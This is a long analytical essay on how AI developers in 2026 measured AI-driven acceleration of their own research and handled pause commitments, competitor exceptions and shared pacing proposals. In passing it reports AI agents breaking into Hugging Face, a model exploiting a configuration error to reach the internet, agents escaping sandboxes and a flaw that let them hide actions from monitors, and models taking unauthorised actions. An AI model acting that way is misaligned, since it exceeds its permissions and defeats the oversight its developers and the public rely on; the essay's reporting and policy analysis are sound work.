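To measure progress more directly, analysts plot the test scores of successive models against time and check whether the line has become steeper. The answer depends on which models they include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one can still argue from public models alone that progress has not accelerated, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. But the scores cover only what tests can measure, and research judgement is hard to test.

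The calculated multiple also depends on the baseline period. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably towards the end of that period, the baseline is too high for the purposes of Anthropic's policy, and the real multiple is larger than the calculated one.

The company must then estimate how much of any acceleration AI caused. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so analysts try to rule out other explanations. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* explains that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning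 behind that number, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. These people know more about their models than any outsider does, but finding that a model has crossed the threshold could delay a product and help competitors. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations helped assess OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none assessed it for self-improvement.

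### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic has the most direct measure of AI R&D automation. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of Claude to overrate its contribution would affect the result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, soon included the figure in a critic's list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to caution.

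The share of the work Claude does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude.

*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its shared programs in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This shows that the company's engineers now work differently, but counts of code are weak evidence of scientific progress.

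Anthropic also tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, automatically scored tasks suit current models, and the result doesn't show that Anthropic can train its largest models 52 times as fast.

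OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

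The announcement doesn't settle whether OpenAI has reached its own threshold, because OpenAI's safety framework has no intern level. The system might be less useful than the mid-career engineer in the definition of High, since it needs so much help. But researchers can run many copies of it, and a large group of interns might be more useful than one good engineer.

All these figures come from the companies themselves, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate them. A high number impresses investors and future employees, but it may also bring a company closer to a threshold that requires costly safeguards.

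### The Opus 5.5 system card

A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The finding was well within the wording of Anthropic's policy, but it held for less than two months.

AI was clearly unable to replace the whole research staff, because it still could not build its successors without people. The result therefore depended on the test for acceleration.

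thezvi reports that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. With the ninefold baseline from the policy's example, a year at 1.5 times the normal pace would bring a 27-fold gain, which is well below the 81-fold gain at double speed. On that estimate, Anthropic had not observed a doubling. But "at least 1.5" is a lower bound, and a lower bound below 2 can't rule out a true value of 2 or more.

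The policy counts a doubling of progress as "attributable to AI" if AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it. Suppose progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. This would meet the threshold, although on a stricter reading it would not, because AI by itself would have made progress only 1.8 times as fast.

The policy also covers expected acceleration, while a finding about sustained acceleration concerns only the past. In September, a company whose acceleration had risen from almost none to 1.5 times within a year had some reason to expect 2 times before long.

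New estimates soon came closer to the threshold. A later system card, for a Haiku model, put the speed-up at about 1.7 times, according to thezvi. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express quotes its main estimate that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR thought that progress had roughly doubled, but that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

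That range includes values on both sides of the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

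Anthropic then published two findings that appear to conflict. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the same change between the two versions of the prospectus.

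Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. He is right, but this also exposes a weakness of system cards. A card about one public model is a poor guide to acceleration, which comes from people, chips and several models working together, and some of the models that matter most may be unreleased. METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from internal models, which had finished training between July and October.

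Anthropic's September finding was therefore defensible but fragile. Some of the later evidence already existed when the company wrote the Opus 5.5 card, but some did not, because at least one internal model was still in training or had only just finished. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

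### Does the alarm come too late?

A disadvantage of a threshold based on acceleration is that the acceleration becomes clear only after several new models, each of which may already have helped to build the next. According to METR's data, progress at Anthropic sped up in about October 2025, and the company announced 13 months later that it had met the threshold. In those 13 months it had made as much progress as it would have made in roughly two years at its former pace.

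OpenAI's lagging indicator could take effect after even more progress has been made. If a generation of models takes four weeks and the speed-up has to last for three months, OpenAI will have built about three more generations before the condition is met. At the pace of 2024, that much progress would have taken 15 months. The leading indicator is meant to give an earlier warning, but it can do so only if someone can recognise a superhuman research scientist when it first appears.

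Such a delay matters more if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and even experts can misjudge the size of that effect. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Safeguards also take time to build. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's threshold as a point by which the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. If that work takes a year and starts only when the threshold is crossed, the safeguards will be a year late, even if the company detects the crossing accurately. A company can avoid this delay by starting well in advance, but then the threshold serves only as a deadline, and the company has to rely on its forecast of when it will be crossed.

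Anthropic can reply that it did apply its threshold on the basis of a forecast. Its November determination rested on future models, and it still considered its newest released model below the threshold. This is an advantage over Google DeepMind's wording, which requires the acceleration to have happened already. But the word "expect" helps only if the company is willing to act on an uncertain expectation, as Anthropic could have done in September.

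Anthropic's own history also supports a case against early alarms. The company decided that its 2023 threshold for self-copying models had been too low to justify the safeguards attached to it. In February 2026, it became hard to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level researcher threshold, though few people would have said that an intelligence explosion was under way. An alarm that goes off for harmless models costs money, and employees may learn to ignore it. Google DeepMind similarly says that security measures too strict for the danger can substantially hinder innovation.

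These are good reasons not to attach the most demanding safeguards to an early sign, but they don't justify having no early sign at all. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger "less demanding versions" of the same precautions, but version 3.4 doesn't contain any.

A company could tie its commitments to a measure such as the R&D Automation Index. If Anthropic had promised to take some inexpensive precautions once Claude led a quarter of its research, the promise would have taken effect in August, three months before the announcement in the prospectus. The index would first need to be improved, because Claude currently helps decide how much of the research it has led.

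## Promises to pause, and the exceptions for competitors

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its policy did not automatically require it to stop training, although until February of that year it had included a promise that might have required this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also promised to hold back models they cannot make safe enough, and all three companies have described how a rival's behaviour could loosen their promises.

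### From threshold to stop

A pause clause commits a developer to stop training or deploying a model that reaches a capability threshold until the safeguards required at that threshold are in place. If the safeguards are ready in time, no pause is needed, so a developer that plans well can make the promise without expecting to pause.

Even when everyone agrees that a model has crossed a threshold, someone must judge whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company's leaders make the final decision. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the level of assurance the framework demands and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". If the people who want to release a model also decide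 how sure they need to be that it is safe, they can avoid a pause without breaking any rule.

Clauses also differ in what they stop. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A High model without safeguards can stay in training and in use inside the company. That gap mattered because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not running on a released product. In September 2026, Altman acknowledged that the industry's older frameworks had focused on finished models and paid less attention to their development, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

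In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The text has no exception for competitors, which makes it stricter on this point than the companies' own policies. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that doesn't want to stop can raise them.

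### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied safeguards to levels of capability. As Williams and Freund summarise it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

This pledge had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under a broader exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to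 regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one, and would no longer pause if it believed it had no lead over its rivals.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also had a political reason. In the blog post that City AM quotes, it complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness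 and economic growth, while safety had made little progress at the federal level.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the first argument if the rival would take no precautions regardless of what others did. However, Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its 2024 footnote would have covered the situation, so Anthropic could have kept the promise until a rival gave the company a reason to loosen it. In the company's favour, people can trust a rule that changes before it becomes a burden more than an exception that the company makes only when it needs one.

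City AM said the change might be the start of a "slippery slope". It also mentioned reports that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic partly because of changes to its safety policy.

Other critics thought Anthropic had misrepresented its original promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company is responsible for that. A commenter on the post cited an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter granted that the description did not explicitly mention pausing alone, but thought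 it would be odd to read it as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

Both sides have a point. The exceptions were in the footnotes, but a reader who knew them would still have expected Anthropic to pause unless a specific event had occurred. Version 3.0 removed the pause although that event had not occurred, so Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than merely using its exception.

The change is also in tension with Anthropic's idea of a race to the top. In his November essay, Amodei calls the forces that lead other companies to copy good practices "very strong". If so, a pause by Anthropic might persuade others to pause. He could reply that a rival loses little by copying a new safety test but a great deal by giving up months of training, so the same forces may not lead it to pause.

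### What remains of Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally, but some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. For example, it has committed to stay in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

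Another commitment depends on Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario based on version 3 of the company's policy, describes Anthropic two months ahead of its rivals with a model it can't show to be safe. In the scenario's reading of the policy, Anthropic must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. A two-month lead would therefore allow at most about two months of safety work.

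That is close to what the race model predicts even without a promise, since the leader in that model takes precautions in proportion to its lead. The clause still has some value because it binds a company that would prefer to keep its lead. But Anthropic has to estimate how far behind its rivals are, including their unreleased models, and a company that underestimates its lead will conclude that it does not have to delay.

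Anthropic says that version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it to. This only confirms a freedom that every company has. Amodei goes further in his November essay. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise takes effect if the people who run the company change their minds.

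For the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic plans in version 3.4 to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to look for ways around its own safeguards until its staff do this better than the outsiders it pays to find them, and to publish risk reports for outside review. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes such plans more fully, are public and Anthropic will grade itself against them, but they are "not hard commitments".

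The recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models could not make anyone, even attackers backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. The developer should also be able to show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, could not misuse the models in this way. If Anthropic can't make these arguments, it has to keep working towards them but doesn't necessarily have to pause.

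It is uncertain whether the old policy would have stopped Anthropic in November. The policy used a different baseline for dramatic acceleration, and the company might have argued that it was still below the threshold. If Anthropic had concluded that it was above the threshold without the required security, it would have had to either pause or invoke the footnote about competitors, and explain its decision publicly in either case.

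### The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that applies if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It does not apply if a rival is only rumoured to be training such a system, or if a rival releases an equally capable system with comparable safeguards.

Before it relaxes its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, and assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

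The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as more companies relax their safeguards, because each additional dangerous system available to the public adds less danger than the one before. Several developers could each pass this test in turn, even though several poorly protected systems are together worse than one. The last condition requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, but they could be only slightly stronger. If safeguards were scored out of ten and two companies at eight both had this exception, a third company at two would allow them both to drop to three.

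Google DeepMind's exception is looser than OpenAI's and has no equivalent of OpenAI's four conditions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The exception could therefore apply if a rival did less than Google recommended, even if that rival had released nothing dangerous.

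There is no public sign that either company has used its exception. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't, because it promised to announce any adjustment, but weaker evidence that Google hasn't.

Altman has since written, in September 2026, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's exception. He might say that safeguards can be looser without being reckless. He also mentioned only American pressure, so it is unclear how OpenAI would respond to a careless release from China. A new framework would be a natural place to settle this.

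OpenAI wants the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, announced in August, to cover training as well as deployment. Much of the current document dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company does not seem to have published a new version by early December. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it still used the old levels, rating the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and, for the first time in a public model, High for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

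OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its document. Altman said in September that the company now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks. The safety case could work as a pause clause for development if OpenAI committed in writing not to start the run when the argument fails.

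### The stops of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. None of these stops publicly met all four steps of a pause clause, with a confirmed threshold and a named missing safeguard. Most came after something had gone wrong.

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Did a written promise require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Only a general promise |
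| OpenAI, August | Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Until each task met the rules | Yes, if Astra was Critical |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in and the warning about Astra | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Only a general promise |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Only a general promise |
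| OpenAI, September | Failures in internal tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Probably |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | No |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a precaution | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | No |

OpenAI's first stop began on 20 July, when it found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), along with the hold on the largest planned run. The hold ended ten days later, according to the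 company's later post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI later described the summer pause as putting a commitment into action. The company commits to "respond appropriately", which may include slowing or stopping, if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. This wording allows a pause, but also almost any other response that OpenAI considers appropriate, so it could hardly have forced the company to stop if its leaders had preferred to carry on.

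The Astra case came closer to a real pause clause. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then its forthcoming flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It stopped any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI stressed that its assessment was preliminary, so it acted earlier than the framework required. A significant number of tasks were still on hold 11 days later.

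OpenAI also introduced a much narrower pause clause that is better defined than the ones in its public policies. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under the company-wide clauses, by contrast, training can continue for months while it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

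### September: a pause, a shelved model and a late announcement

In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The earlier date is probably a mistake.

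OpenAI used the pause to let teams of its agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access for frontier training, and ended the pause. It said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

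OpenAI itself decided to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

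OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks rivals and regulators who had heard about the pause had no public notice that it was over. In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman again mention the September pause without giving an end date. A rival who wanted to match OpenAI's restraint would have needed that date, so a pause clause should require developers to announce the end of a pause as promptly as its start.

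The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate matter. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. thezvi wrote in *AI #188* that OpenAI "was forced to pull" the model because of alignment failures. OpenAI's framework probably did require the company to withhold it. Models with High or Critical cyber capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, including safeguards against misalignment, and GPT-6.1 Astra would almost certainly have been in one of those categories. It is the best example so far of a model that was withheld at the last step before release, although only a brief account of the tests it failed is public.

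### Anthropic's two delays

Around the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training over the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models involved were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test.

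During the pause, Anthropic stopped developing new product features, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers safety and security work. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could go back to its usual job. This gave every team a reason to finish the work, but also a reason to interpret the criteria generously.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because Anthropic said no incident had prompted it. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving to alignment, security and monitoring, and that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security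 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

This is the only stop in the table that the company did not attribute to an incident or a worrying test result. It came less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, so a pause clause might have produced the same delay. But Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary and did not cite its policy. The delay covers only pretraining, and the announcement does not rule out further training of existing models in the meantime. The internal models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration can also continue to help with research, subject to the company's new waiting period.

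Anthropic made no publicly known pause under its old promise in the two and a half years that the promise was part of its policy. In the nine months after dropping it, the company stopped some of its training twice. This suggests that a visible accident, or the prospect of a public offering under close scrutiny, can lead a company to pause more easily than a threshold written years in advance. It doesn't mean that the promise was worthless, since AI systems had become much more dangerous by the time of the two stops. Relying on accidents is also risky, because the next one may do much more damage than the break-in at Hugging Face.

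### What rivals did meanwhile

The other companies did not wait when OpenAI slowed down in August. PYMNTS headlined its report *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In late September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon just as OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra. Google claimed that Argon performed at the level of the best models, though thezvi pointed out that he could not yet try it. That same week, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that it presented as nearly as good as Astra, at the same price as Argon.

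Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had also come out in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in early November. Later that month, thezvi's *AI #196* described the response to another Google model, Gemini Neon, as "remarkably positive". There is no public sign that Google paused any training during these months. Google did not report a comparable incident, so the lack of a pause doesn't show that its safeguards were weaker than its rivals'.

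OpenAI recovered quickly, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 26 November, eight weeks after training resumed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but these don't suggest that it had fallen behind.

Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They don't put a figure on it, and outsiders can't tell when GPT-6.2 Astra would have appeared without the pause, which lasted about 3 per cent of a year. The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more in the long run, since it continues after the pause and, by OpenAI's estimate, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

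Anthropic had warned in February that a developer who paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals. The events of 2026 show that a large company can survive a pause of a few weeks, especially if it keeps selling its existing models. They are weaker evidence about pausing alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer and each could see that its closest rival was also in difficulty. Nobody has tried pausing until a difficult safeguard is ready. If security against the best-equipped states took a year to build, a company that waited for it would be several model generations behind.

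As AI speeds up research, a developer that pauses also loses more progress. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, as METR estimates, stopping all of its research for six weeks would now lose it as much progress as it used to make in twelve, and a rival moving at the same speed would gain that much on it. The acceleration that gives a developer the best reason to pause therefore also puts it further behind if it pauses alone. Altman and Brockman argue on similar grounds for shared standards, so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage.

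## Proposals for a shared limit on AI capabilities

If every developer had to observe the same limit, none would fall behind its rivals or lose customers to them by stopping there. They could all keep selling the models they already had.

A shared limit is harder to set up than a pause by one company. If Calder pauses alone, it can use its own tests and resume when its own staff are satisfied. If Calder and Marlow agree to stop at the same point, they need a measure that gives comparable results for both companies' models, a maximum level on that measure, and a condition for exceeding it. Each also has to trust the other's figures, or it will suspect the other of secretly passing the limit.

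A simultaneous pause and a capability limit also affect the leading company differently. If both companies began a six-month pause on the same day, Calder would keep its lead. Under a capability limit, Calder would reach the limit first and have to wait while Marlow caught up. A company that is sure of its lead therefore has a reason to prefer a simultaneous pause.

### Appeals from 2023 to 2025

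*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter, called for a six-month pause, which outsiders could verify, in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It asked developers to write shared safety protocols during the pause and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter didn't explain how to tell whether a model still in training would exceed GPT-4. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, unveiled his AI company xAI that July.

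In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Supporters of the letter could answer that laws and agreements also take time, and that negotiations begun in 2023 might have produced results by 2026. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

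In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building a new system of similar or greater ability. This red line permits any self-improvement in which an engineer approves and assists with each step. The group met again in Venice that autumn, but no major AI power has made the red line law.

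In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and no country adopted the ban. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement made the end of the halt depend on safety rather than a date. But it did not specify how many scientists would have to agree, and developers could disagree in good faith about whether a model was superintelligent.

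### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, makes the more modest request that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The signatories warn that such research could move faster than people can understand or control.

The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They propose no limit and don't commit their employers to anything, so someone who thinks a slowdown is overdue can sign alongside someone who hopes never to need one. This helps explain why so many senior people signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

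The signatories' views differ widely in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, expects enormous benefits from the coming intelligence explosion and wants tools for pacing only the riskiest capabilities. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Sutskever thinks pacing can work only if it is international, and warns that doing it badly could make things worse.

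Sutskever's condition would rule out starting with American companies alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States could start with domestic rules because these would also slow China. Chinese companies learn from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American models were weaker, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and less reason to steal.

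ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American companies so closely. It concludes that limits on American computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, a limit could begin without China. The conclusion depends on how much Chinese companies rely on following American ones, which is hard to measure from outside and could change once there was less to follow.

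### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan for pacing AI development. He said it was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

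Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this at once, but did not commit to the later steps. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". A shared limit would be part of this step, and Amodei acknowledged that some versions of it would need government help. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

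Other companies responded quickly. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. But Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed "variations" on the plan. None of them had to accept a particular limit, because Amodei had not proposed one.

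Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that the essay's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers may have insisted on that sentence to protect the company from investors' claims, but it accurately describes the second step, which binds nobody until the companies agree on something.

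By November, Leicht (2026) was complaining in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant in practice, and that this let opponents attack plans nobody had made and supporters promise benefits no actual plan would deliver. Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested something to measure.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. In his view, modern AI mostly consists of training a very large predictor and then bringing out what it has learned. If he is right, new abilities come from better prediction, and tracking prediction is the best way to follow progress.

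A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that comes next a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is near 0 when p is near 1, and 0.69 when p is one half. The cross-entropy loss is the average loss over all the tokens in a test text. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so log-perplexity equals cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

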